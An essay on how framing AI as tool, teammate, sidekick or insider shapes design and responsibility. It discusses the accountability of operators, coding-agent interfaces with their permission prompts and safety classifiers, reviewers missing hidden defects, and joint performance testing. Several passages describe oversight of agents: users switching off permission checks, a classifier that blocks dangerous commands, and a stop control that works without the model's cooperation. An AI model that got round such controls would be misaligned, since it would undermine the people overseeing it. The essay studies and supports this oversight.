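Even if only people can be responsible for a failure, the person nearest to it may not be. In a 2019 paper, *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the operator can absorb the blame for a failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

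One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but the light only showed that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made serious mistakes while working from misleading information. The 737 MAX pilots were in a worse position, because their manual did not mention the system they were fighting. Anyone who blamed the pilots because they were in charge and software can't be responsible would have blamed the people with the least chance to understand the fault.

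Elish doesn't hold the machine responsible either, so her argument is compatible with Shneiderman's. But it shows that his is incomplete, because even with the computer ruled out, the operator, the designer, the manager who approved the system and the executive who bought it could all still be responsible.

Wiles and colleagues recommend giving each AI agent a human owner who is explicitly accountable for its work. HCAMag quotes Wiles as saying that this owner should be held responsible if the agent does something wrong. This would prevent managers from leaving the blame with Kevin, but it could also create a crumple zone. In the experiment, managers who saw the "AI tool" label had about four minutes for each document and caught only 41 per cent of the errors on average. An employer who imposed the same deadline and punished managers for every missed error would be holding them responsible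 for a workload they hadn't chosen. The paper also recommends minimum standards for reviewing important work, and those standards would need to give reviewers enough time.

With the "AI tool" label, the managers assigned 59 per cent of the responsibility to themselves, 21 per cent to their team, 14 per cent to the AI and only about 5 per cent to the organization's leaders. Yet leaders usually decide which system to buy, whether a manager may refuse to use it, and how many documents each manager has to review. In companies that list AI agents, the "AI employee" label did not increase the leaders' share.

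An operator with limited control may still deserve some blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could have watched the road and braked. But Uber had assigned her the kind of long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge warned about, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company.

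Responsibility also includes the duty to compensate the victim and fix the system, and a company can do both even if none of its employees deserves punishment. To decide whether an operator deserves blame, investigators need to know what the operator could see, how much time they had and whether they had the authority to stop the machine.

Calling a system a tool can also be unfair to its operators. A person who uses a tool is responsible for the results, so a company that calls a largely independent agent a tool can make its customers sound responsible for actions they could not predict. Shneiderman's definition of a supertool avoids this if companies follow it, because it requires that the user be able to predict, steer and reverse what the machine does. A company that can't provide those controls has a weak case for holding the user fully responsible.

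### What a change of label leaves out

In the document experiment, ALEX-3 was only a name attached to a finished document, so it could not explain its figures to the managers or flag uncertain ones. A system built to work as a teammate might do both, which could make errors easier to find. It might also produce so many drafts that nobody had time to read them. An experiment that keeps the output the same can't measure either effect.

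Labels may also matter less when people can see how their group behaves. In a cooperation game in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), the group's behaviour predicted how much people cooperated, but the label "human" or "AI" did not. Most players with an AI-labelled partner saw it more as a tool than as a teammate. The game didn't test whether calling the partner a "tool" or a "teammate" would change how people behaved.

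Researchers would need to test two systems under two labels to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the design. Suppose reviewers catch 40 of every 100 errors when a simple drafting program is called a tool, and 33 when it is called an employee. A second program flags its low-confidence figures, and reviewers catch 60 errors when it is called a tool and 53 when it is called an employee. Reviewers catch 20 more errors with the second program and 7 fewer under the "employee" label. Researchers who tested only the first program would see the label's effect but not the larger effect of the design.

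## Coding agents: similar models behind different interfaces

Programming products are fairly close to that kind of test, because their makers put similar language models behind very different designs. In 2026 a developer can have AI suggest code inside an editor, steer an agent from a phone, assign a bug to an agent as if to a colleague, or supervise several agents from a dashboard.

Suppose a gym's billing program totals each member's payments but fails to subtract refunds, so a member who paid $40 and got it all back still has a total of $40. Whoever fixes the bug will usually submit a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before someone merges it into the main code.

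### The refund bug in four products

In an editor, the developer finds the line that skips refunds and starts to rewrite it. Copilot, an AI assistant from GitHub and its owner Microsoft, shows a possible ending in dimmed text. The developer presses Tab to accept it, Escape to dismiss it, or another shortcut to take only the next word. As Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* explains, Copilot also uses recent edits to suggest the next one, which may be elsewhere in the file. The dimmed text is a small version of a supertool's preview, and a line or two is easy to judge. Copilot can sometimes suggest a correction to faulty logic, but it can also repeat mistakes from the surrounding code, such as another calculation that ignores refunds.

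A developer using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, describes a bug, and the agent finds the faulty line, edits it and runs the tests. Remote Control lets the developer direct the agent from a phone while it works on the developer's own computer. According to Anthropic, the phone shows the conversation, the changed lines of code and any background tasks, which the developer can stop. The phone can also alert the developer when the agent needs a decision, and a request for permission stays open until somebody answers.

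Remote Control is the closest of the four to a tele-bot, and it shares the usual tele-bot problem when the connection fails. The app shows that it has lost contact but not whether the agent is still working, so somebody has to check the computer.

The third developer opens the bug report in GitHub's issue tracker, a shared list of bugs and requests, and assigns it to Copilot from the list of people who could take it on. Copilot acknowledges the job with an eyes emoji. It then opens a draft pull request, posts status messages as it works and requests a review when it finishes, as Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* describes. Teams can also assign it work from chat programs such as Slack.

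This looks much more like a teammate, but Copilot doesn't follow the discussion as a colleague would. According to GitHub, Copilot receives the comments already on the bug report when somebody assigns it the task, but not later ones. If a colleague comments there an hour later that partial refunds are wrong too, Copilot won't receive that information unless somebody repeats it on the pull request.

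GitHub also limits what Copilot can do. Copilot can write to only one branch (a separate line of work within the project) and cannot approve or merge its own pull requests. By default, a person must press a button before the project's automated workflows run on Copilot's code, because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets.

One of the approval rules fits the teammate metaphor badly. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, the approval of the developer who gave Copilot the task does not count, so somebody else has to approve the change. A developer who had assigned the bug to a human colleague could normally review that colleague's work. The rule treats the developer more like the author of the change, as one would treat the user of a tool.

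The fourth developer has several jobs to hand out. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* gives the examples of fixing a bug, reviewing a pull request and investigating a test that fails only sometimes. Each job gets its own agent and a row on the screen that shows whether the agent is working, has finished or needs an answer. The row also has a one-line summary written by a smaller model. The developer can answer a question in a panel or open the full conversation. Each agent normally edits a separate copy of the code and saves its work there without asking. It may open a draft pull request, but Anthropic instructs it never to merge one.

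The dashboard makes it easy to stop an agent, but also to lose its work. Pressing Ctrl+X stops the selected agent. Pressing Ctrl+X again within two seconds deletes the agent's row and usually its copy of the code, including changes the agent has not yet saved to the project's history.

| | Suggestions in an editor | Agent steered from a phone | Agent assigned in an issue tracker | Dashboard of agents |
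|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Copilot inline suggestions | Claude Code Remote Control | Copilot cloud agent | Claude Code agent view |
| Who starts the work | The developer, by typing | The developer, by describing the bug | Whoever assigns the bug report | The developer, once for each agent |
| When the software asks permission | Before each suggestion enters the code | Before individual actions in manual mode, and much less often in auto mode | Before automated workflows run | As in any Claude Code session, with the question in the agent's row |
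| What people can stop or undo | Dismiss a suggestion, or undo it after accepting | Redirect the agent, stop its background tasks, restore earlier code | Request changes or close the pull request | Stop any agent, or discard its copy of the code |
| What the screen shows | Dimmed text in the code | The conversation and the changed lines | Status messages, a log and the proposed change | One line for each agent |
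| Who approves the change | The developer | The developer, plus any reviewers the project requires | Someone other than the person who assigned it, if the project requires approval | The developer, plus any reviewers the project requires |

### Whether people read permission prompts

The table shows when each product asks for permission, but not whether users read the prompts. Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That could be reasonable, because most of the commands are harmless.

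Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, it replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, so each prompt gave less protection as the number of prompts increased.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, software that judges whether each action is safe. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

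The experiment probably makes people look somewhat worse than they are. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and somebody with access to a real customer database might read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers and the classifier refused, which matters because a useless classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent.

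But many users already bypass the permission prompts. By June 2026, about 48 per cent of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let it run practically any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Without automatic checks, these users would have had hardly any.

The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes. For the refund bug, a plan might be to subtract refunds from the total and add a test, and the developer can compare that with what they want. A single command to open a file gives them much less to judge. People also reject sound plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes. Still, a designer who wants people to exercise control would do better to ask them about the plan than about every command.

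### "Looks Fine to Me"

Developers who approve a good plan still have to check the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people do this. One of the researchers was Pattie Maes, who argued for software agents in the 1997 debates with Shneiderman.

The 36 participants each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks in Python. The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In two tasks its code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a defect that the checks did not detect. Participants had to pass the checks before they could hand in their work, but they knew the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

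When the checks failed, participants readily noticed that something was wrong. With hidden defects, they found and fixed the problem in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 per cent. The rate varied greatly between tasks:

| What the code should do | Hidden defect | Cases fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in each room | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| List who attended each class | Leaves people out of their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) |
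| Show each machine's current status | Uses the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Put a waiting list in order | Uses the first request listed instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) |

The refund bug was the easiest to find, but some checks were bound to miss it. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal it, and testing a cancelled charge would not, because the code handled that case correctly. To find the bug, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the total was zero, or notice the mistake by reading the code.

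In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the agent's work beyond the compulsory tests. In 30 of those 65, their checks produced no evidence that could reveal the defect. They often reran an old example or told the agent to check its own code. In the other 35 cases they produced the evidence, but in five of them they did not realize what it meant, and in another four they recognized the defect but could not fix it. Participants fixed two more defects in other ways.

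They also usually didn't realize when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. On the class-times task, which only one person in 12 got right, average confidence was 4.08. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, since people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other generally rated themselves as more thorough on the one they fixed.

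Participants with more skill in Python fixed more of the hidden defects: 17 per cent for beginners, 39 per cent for intermediate programmers and 57 per cent for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, but they must have spent some of the extra time making the repair.

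After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and their success rate on hidden defects then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They recognized more of the defects, though they didn't check more often. One participant said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions", so the improvement may be smaller for developers who don't expect one. A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the apparently rapid decline could be due to chance.

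Dissanayake and colleagues did not compare interfaces. In real projects, which are much larger than these tasks, developers may know the code better but also have more of it to check. The result is a problem for all four products, because a developer using any of them can be looking at code that runs and tests that pass. On Anthropic's dashboard, a pull request's number turns green when its checks have passed and no review is blocking it. If none of the gym's tests includes a refund, the number can turn green while members' totals are still wrong. The researchers suggest that systems point out which requirements the tests have not covered. For the gym, that could be a simple warning that no test includes a refund.

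### How many agents developers run

Careful checking becomes harder when several agents finish at about the same time. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* presents the dashboard as a solution to the "overloaded mental ledger" that developers had to keep while switching among windows. *ParallelPilot* (2026) supports this account of the problem. In its first-stage interviews, 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents said it was a burden to coordinate them and notice which had finished, stalled or needed an answer.

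Most developers don't yet run many agents at once. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* examined 30 days of Claude Code use and found that 84 per cent of users never ran more than two agents at the same time, 11.4 per cent reached three, and 4.7 per cent reached four or more. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that 86.6 per cent of its most active users had started a conversation with one agent while another was running, compared with 25.2 per cent of users between the middle and the top tenth by activity.

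These figures are compatible, because someone who runs two agents is in Jellyfish's largest group and also counts towards Cursor's 86.6 per cent. Neither figure shows how well people supervised the agents. A dashboard helps developers notice an agent's questions sooner but does not make its answers faster to check. By the fan-out formula, a developer whose agents each work alone for 30 minutes can handle six of them if each result takes 6 minutes of the developer's time, but fewer than four if it takes 11.

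### Two meanings of "human control"

Users of agents also differ over what they want to control. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compared two new Reddit communities. One was for people who run OpenClaw, an agent they install and manage themselves. The other was about Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people mostly watch. The study used 2,733 posts and comments from the communities' first eight days, ending on 6 February 2026.

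Researchers used software to sort 698 discussion threads into three topics by vocabulary, and one analyst matched each topic to a theme. In the OpenClaw community, the theme of human control accounted for 55 per cent of the discussion and delegating tasks for 35 per cent. In the Moltbook community, human control accounted for 20 per cent and reliability and the risk of failure for 79 per cent. The cosine similarity between the two sets of proportions was 0.37, where 1 means identical proportions and 0 means no overlap.

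Shi and DiFranzo conclude that OpenClaw's users understood control as limits on what an agent may do, with permissions and ways to reverse its actions, and that Moltbook's observers cared more about whether they could trust an agent's posts and who was responsible for them. The conclusion about Moltbook is less secure, because its main theme in the shared analysis was reliability, and the emphasis on trust comes from a separate reading of that community's posts. Three topics are also a very coarse summary of 698 threads.

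The distinction is still useful for the refund bug. A developer who wants the first kind of control will ask which files the agent can change and how to restore them. A customer reading a reply to their bug report may want to know whether a person wrote it and who will correct any mistakes. Neither a permission prompt nor a label saying "written by AI" would meet both needs.

### Several framings in one product

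Companies let their customers use more than one of these designs. GitHub's *Application card* describes a "command-line tool", an "asynchronous agent" and a desktop application for directing several agents, all under the name Copilot. Microsoft says developers can keep using inline suggestions while an agent works. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* distinguishes agents in the editor, which need the developer's active participation, from the agent that takes assignments, but a developer can assign a bug to that agent without leaving the editor.

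Claude Code's users can change how closely they work with the agent in the middle of a job. A developer can discuss the refund bug with it in detail, press one key to move the conversation to the dashboard, and later use a phone to answer a question. The model and the task stay the same while the developer goes from close collaboration to occasional supervision, so it makes little sense to ask whether Claude Code as a whole is a tool, a tele-bot or a teammate.

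People who build such systems mix the framings too. Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, interviewed 13 developers at Microsoft who worked with groups of AI agents. The developers described these groups as "teams" with roles such as assistant and reviewer, but the arrangements they imagined ranged from the AI doing most of the work to the user keeping control.

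Like the three writing programs with nearly identical functions, Remote Control and the dashboard can look very different while using the same Claude model. Remote Control shows the developer a whole conversation, while the dashboard shows a single line. This difference may not come from a metaphor. Nobody can follow ten full conversations at once, so a designer would have to shorten them whatever the agents were called.

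### Testing the interface alone

Ordinary use can't show which interface leads to the best supervision, because the tasks, users and models also differ. Developers presumably use inline suggestions for small edits and the dashboard for batches of larger jobs. The most active users run more agents at once. Microsoft's editor has a separate setting for the model that writes inline suggestions, so models can differ even within one product. Anthropic reports that auto mode's users on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25 per cent more pull requests, but people with more work to delegate may be more likely to use auto mode. The number of pull requests also doesn't show how many contained a bug like the one in the gym's program.

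To isolate the effect of the interface, researchers could prepare a set of finished changes to the same program, some correct and some with hidden defects. They would randomly assign developers to receive these changes as suggestions in an editor, messages in a phone conversation, pull requests or rows on a dashboard. Every developer would have the same bug reports, test results, time limit and means of running the code. The researchers would count the defects each group caught. They would also count the correct changes each group rejected, because a group could catch every defect by rejecting everything.

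Each defect would have to appear equally often in all four interfaces. Otherwise, a group given the refund bug would seem far better than one given the overlapping classes. The experiment would also need to be large. Suppose each developer reviews one faulty change, and 39 per cent find the defect with one interface and 54 per cent with another. The researchers would need about 170 people per interface to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

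However, a comparison of finished changes does not test how developers steer an agent while it works. A developer who watches the agent from a phone might stop it before it writes a faulty line, while one who reviews a pull request sees the code only afterwards. In a second stage, each group would therefore work with a live agent. The agents would have the same model, permissions and instructions, and independent programmers would judge the final code. *ParallelPilot* used a smaller design of this kind, in which 16 developers completed matched coding tasks with and without an added layer for monitoring their agents. Because each developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

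## Proposals to replace the choice between tool and teammate

An experiment can measure how well a developer and an agent perform together, regardless of what anyone calls the agent. Some researchers think design should also start from this joint performance. McCarthy sorts the field into three schools: Shneiderman and others who favour tools, researchers such as Endsley and Cooke who favour teammates, and an "emerging" school that finds both words misleading and studies the joint activity of people and machines.

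### People and machines as one system

The emerging school dates back to 1985, when David Woods, who later helped write the ten challenges for machine team players, defined a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan, monitor and change its actions. A person fits this definition, and so does a search drone that turns back when its battery runs low. Woods argued that engineers should design people and machines together, as a joint cognitive system. He wrote that the two had "partial and overlapping expertise" and could do better together than either could alone.

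Erik Hollnagel and Woods developed the idea in a 2005 book, *Joint Cognitive Systems*. In their approach, where the system ends depends on the purpose of the analysis. If engineers want to know whether an operator can hold a drone steady in wind, the system is the operator, the drone and the controls. To find out why a search took six hours, they also have to include the coordinator, the searchers on foot and the radios.

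This changes what engineers measure. Suppose new software spots more of the people in a drone's pictures but also marks many rocks as people. Its detection rate has gone up, but if the operator spends the afternoon sending searchers to check rocks, the searchers will find the hiker later than before. Shneiderman's two-axis map would not show this delay either, because it rates only automation and control.

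McCarthy found few measured examples of people and machines doing better together than either did alone. In the one he describes, a 2019 experiment on identifying chemical compounds, chemists were right about 66 per cent of the time, the machine 72 per cent and the two together 76 per cent. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to help where people were better at the task than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better, although the chemists' experiment showed a gain even though the machine was more accurate than they were.

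### Testing the pair as the work gets harder

Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and colleagues at Ohio State University began developing joint activity testing in 2020. The testers choose cases that range from easy to very hard, including some where the machine does badly. People work through the cases with different versions of the machine, and usually without it too. The testers then plot joint performance against difficulty. Ohio State's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls this plot a Joint Performance Graph. A line that falls steeply as the cases get harder indicates a brittle system.

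Suppose searchers using drone A find the hiker within an hour in 95 per cent of searches in clear weather, 90 per cent in light fog and 30 per cent in thick fog. The figures for drone B are 85, 80 and 70 per cent. If eight searches in ten are in clear weather, one in light fog and one in thick fog, drone A has the better average, 88 per cent against 83. But a rescue service that saw the graph might well choose drone B, because people are more likely to get lost in thick fog and less likely to find their own way out.

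The researchers also want to use the graphs to predict what will happen in untested conditions. This is the riskiest part of the method, because a line that slopes gently through every tested case could still drop sharply just beyond the last one.

Morey, Rayo and Woods describe their largest test in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive care cases and rate their concern about each patient. Every case included a display of vital signs and laboratory results. Participants reviewed some cases without AI help. In others, they saw the AI's percentage estimate that the patient would need emergency care, its notes marking relevant data, or both. Participants scored well if they were more concerned about the patients who turned out to be emergencies than about the others.

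Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. The percentages measure the change in how well participants told emergencies from other cases. For instance, if unaided participants rated emergencies 3 points higher than other cases, a 60 per cent improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100 per cent decline would close it, and a 120 per cent decline would leave them more worried about the patients who were in no danger than about the emergencies.

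An average could easily hide this. The midpoints of the two ranges are a gain of 60 per cent when the AI is right and a loss of 108 per cent when it is wrong. If the AI is wrong in one case in ten, the average is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108, a gain of about 43 per cent. This calculation treats every case as one of the two extremes, but a hospital that looked only at the average would probably buy the system.

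The AI did badly on some cases that participants handled easily on their own, so in theory each could have corrected the other, but participants did not reliably recognize when a prediction was wrong. The notes didn't help much, even when the data they marked did not support the prediction. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the prediction appeared in a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". In the 2016 experiment on agent transparency, people who directed uncrewed vehicles made better choices when they saw the agent's reasons. The display may explain the difference, since the nurses had to work out for themselves that the marked data contradicted the prediction.

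Most participants were undergraduates, and they rated records rather than caring for patients who could answer questions. Twelve licensed nurses are too few to establish how experienced staff would do. The method is also slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone. Most of the laboratory's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants.

### What it does, how it feels and who answers for it

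A graph of joint performance can't decide who should be responsible when a nurse and an AI both miss an emergency. *Beyond the Dichotomy of Tool vs. Teammate*, a paper that ten researchers presented at the BritCHI conference in London in November 2026, treats this as a separate question. RC Trust's *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a summary from the German research centre where two of them work, sets out three perspectives. Applied to Team Agent, the software that joined office chats, they look like this:

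| Perspective | What it asks | An answer for Team Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What does the system do, and how independently? | It files bugs and contacts people without being asked |
| Experiential | How do people see it and treat it? | Many users see it as a junior colleague or "talkative intern" |
| Normative | What should it be allowed to do, and who is accountable? | It must not use private conversations in a group, and people answer for its mistakes |

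The distinction resolves part of the disagreement over "teammate". Shneiderman rejects the word partly on normative grounds, because a computer cannot be responsible, while the National Academies committee accepts it on functional grounds, because a machine can do work that depends on other people's work. Both want people to remain in charge, so on this point they disagree more about the word than about the machines. An employee can think of a chatbot as a teammate without contradicting either position.

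Sorting the meanings of "teammate" leaves other disputes unresolved. Researchers who agree to discuss only function still disagree about how much independence or mutual dependence a teammate needs. Sorting the meanings also does not test Shneiderman's claim that the word misleads designers.

The three perspectives also affect one another. A company can declare its managers fully responsible for an AI's drafts, but in the document experiment, some managers took less responsibility when they read that an "AI employee" had written the drafts. RC Trust similarly argues that when software converses naturally and makes suggestions unasked, people may treat it as a social partner whatever its official role.

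Even the experiential question may have two answers. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (Gulay, Picco and colleagues, 2025) describes a mismatch between how people say they regard a conversational agent and how they interact with it. McCarthy recommends a questionnaire by Kevin Wynne and Joseph Lyons that rates how much a machine seems like a teammate on six dimensions, such as apparent goodwill and richness of communication. A questionnaire would capture only what people say, so researchers would also need to watch them at work.

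### The sidekick

Other researchers have looked for a better metaphor. Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023), in *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, propose the sidekick, such as Batman's butler Alfred or Han Solo's companion Chewbacca. A sidekick does some of the work and makes the rest easier, anticipates what the hero needs, and keeps out of the way. Bruni and colleagues reviewed more than a dozen of their own projects and voted on six design principles: automate work that doesn't need a human brain, fit the user's workflow, earn trust by being open about limits, learn from feedback, prefer simplicity to cleverness, and show each user only what suits them.

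They describe three prototypes for the US military. ALFRED searches hundreds of thousands of documents for Army intelligence analysts and prepares summaries in the background, without interrupting them. CHEWBACCA displays repair instructions in augmented-reality glasses, so that junior aircraft mechanics don't have to leaf through a manual. It normally shows just a list of tools and the steps, with tips from other mechanics. MAVERICK uses three kinds of chart and simple controls to help missile-defence analysts find patterns in simulator output.

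The metaphor leads to definite design choices, some of which contradict Shneiderman's. ALFRED's screen shows four types of data because a sidekick should not overwhelm the hero, whereas Shneiderman wanted thousands of items on a screen. An analyst who sees only what ALFRED selects as relevant could miss the unusual document that matters most. A system that has learned to be as discreet as a butler might also give no warning until someone asks.

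A team that wanted a supertool could just as well have designed CHEWBACCA, since the mechanic does all the repairs and the glasses replace a book. Bruni and colleagues call their metaphor "orthogonal" to the choice between tool and teammate but admit that others might place it between the two. They report no experiment on whether sidekicks work better and leave comparison with other frameworks to later research. "Sidekick" is a trademark of Aptima, the company where two of them worked.

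### A voice that changes character

A voice assistant may need more than one metaphor, because people use it to set timers, look up facts and pass the time. In *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces*, Desai, Chin and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that changed its manner depending on the task.

They first asked 130 people to rate 20 metaphors, from "boss" to "family pet", on two seven-point scales: how formal each one was, and how dominant. The same people rated how formal and dominant a voice assistant should be in 20 situations, which the researchers grouped into commands, requests for information, socializing and recovery from errors. They then calculated the distance between each metaphor and each group:

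distance = √[(difference in formality)² + (difference in dominance)²].

People wanted an assistant recovering from an error to score 4.49 for formality and 2.90 for dominance. Of the 20 metaphors, the closest was a search engine, which they rated 4.28 and 3.12, a distance of √(0.21² + 0.22²), or about 0.30. By the same method, a genie came closest for commands, an admirer for socializing and the computer in *Star Trek* for information.

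Some of these differences were small. For information requests, the *Star Trek* computer's distance was 0.63, compared with about 0.65 for a customer service agent and 0.68 for a search engine. The genie may also have done well partly because people's ratings of it varied widely. Scattered ratings tend to average out near the middle of the scale, which is roughly where people wanted the assistant to be for commands.

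In the second study, 91 people listened to two recorded conversations with an assistant called Z. In one, Z gave Google Assistant's replies from October 2024. In the other, Z gave the weather like a genie ("A splendid day awaits"), complimented the user's taste before telling a joke, reported a football score in the clipped style of *Star Trek*, and handled an ambiguous question like a search engine.

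| Rating | Changing metaphor | Google Assistant | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (out of 7) | 5.29 | 4.79 | Yes |
| Intention to adopt (out of 7) | 4.40 | 4.02 | Yes |
| Likability (out of 5) | 4.16 | 3.93 | Yes |
| Trust (out of 7) | 5.64 | 5.63 | No |
| Intelligence (out of 5) | 4.09 | 4.20 | No |

The changes of metaphor may not have caused the improvement. The new version was also chattier and more flattering, and it gave a more useful answer to one question. When asked Johnny Walker's age, both versions assumed the user meant the whisky, but only the new one asked whether they meant the fighter. Desai and colleagues did not test a version that stayed a friendly genie throughout, which could have separated the effect of changing metaphors from the effect of friendliness.

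Nobody in the study spoke to Z. A compliment before a joke may be pleasant at first but become tiresome within a week, and one listener already considered the extra words "a waste of time".

### People as the tools

In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual roles. Their AI plans the work, divides it into steps and calls on a person much as an AI agent calls on a calculator or a search engine. Before starting, it receives a profile of the person's abilities, knowledge and preferences, and the decisions that need their approval. It asks for help when a step depends on any of these.

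Waymo's remote agents already work in much this way, and critics could say that the company has made them into tools of the car.

Tang and colleagues tested the idea with 32 people, half of whom planned trips and half of whom outlined stories. Each person spent 15 minutes on each of two similar tasks, one with the AI in the lead and one leading an ordinary chat program. Both systems used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the same supporting software. Travel plans scored 86.7 per cent for accuracy when the AI led and 72.7 per cent when the person led. Independent readers also preferred the stories made with the AI in the lead, which won 61 per cent of their comparisons, while the others won 37 per cent. The writers reported about a fifth less mental effort when the AI led, but the reduction for the travellers was not statistically significant.

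The AI that took the lead was also instructed to encourage people, show emotion and guide them step by step, so better questions and a friendlier manner could explain some of the gain. The paper emphasises significant results, which makes the overall picture look more favourable. The tasks were also short, and nobody had to take the trip.

Participants often called the AI a partner, although its software listed the participants as tools. Some felt "carried along", and Tang and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints where people can review progress. A harder problem is that the AI decides when to ask. It can ask about a preference it has identified as missing, but if it misreads the budget and doesn't detect the error, nothing prompts it to ask. Tang and colleagues maintain that the word "tool" does not reduce people's authority or responsibility. But someone who answered eight questions about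 a plan without ever seeing all of it could fairly object if their employer blamed them for its failure.

### The powerful insider

Most of these proposals assume that the machine is trying to help. In October 2026 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, argued instead that companies should treat advanced AI models like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. He also said that an authorized person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.

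In security work, an insider is someone with legitimate access who could do harm by mistake, out of malice or because somebody has stolen their password. Companies limit what insiders can reach, record what they do and cut off their access when necessary. Courts can't imprison a model as they can a dishonest employee, so a company has to rely more on limiting the model's access and cutting it off when necessary.

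The stop control should not depend on the model's cooperation, so pressing it should cut the model's access to accounts and networks instead of sending it a message asking it to stop. Somebody with the authority to press it has to be awake and know what the model is doing. Engineers also need to plan for half-finished work. If a manager stops an agent after it has paid 400 of 900 employees, the company needs a reliable list of those 400, or it may pay some people twice and others not at all.

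The "insider" metaphor gives designers less help with ordinary work. It suggests access controls, logs and an off switch, but not how to show a nurse a prediction or how a drone should propose a route. If designers apply it too strictly, it could also bring back the constant permission requests that Claude Code's users learned to approve without reading.

### Whether designers need a picture

The obvious objection to a neutral term such as "joint cognitive system" is that it doesn't suggest any particular screen, whereas an engineer who hears "remote eyes and hands" can start sketching a video feed and a joystick. McCarthy says the joint-activity approach is less a design metaphor than a collection of methods and theories. He adopts its emphasis on measuring the whole team but still finds "teammate" the most compelling metaphor to use within it, because people have about 200,000 years of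 experience working in teams and know what to expect from one another.

Bruni and colleagues add that metaphors are practical because they help engineers explain a design to the people who will pay for it or use it. The team also used its principles to choose among features. A programmer, a psychologist and an Army analyst can all judge whether Alfred would show Batman a particular screen.

McCarthy also expects users to see intelligent machines as teammates whatever designers call them. The evidence is mixed, since ChatGPT's users rated "tool" highest among metaphors for it in 2024. But if users will supply their own metaphor, designers can't avoid the problem by not choosing one.

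However, a vivid picture can mislead designers. The builders of Shneiderman's rescue robot may have clearly pictured it as a colleague who reports back. Joint activity testing would probably have exposed their mistake, and would have worked equally well if they had pictured a sidekick, but it would not have helped them decide what to build first.

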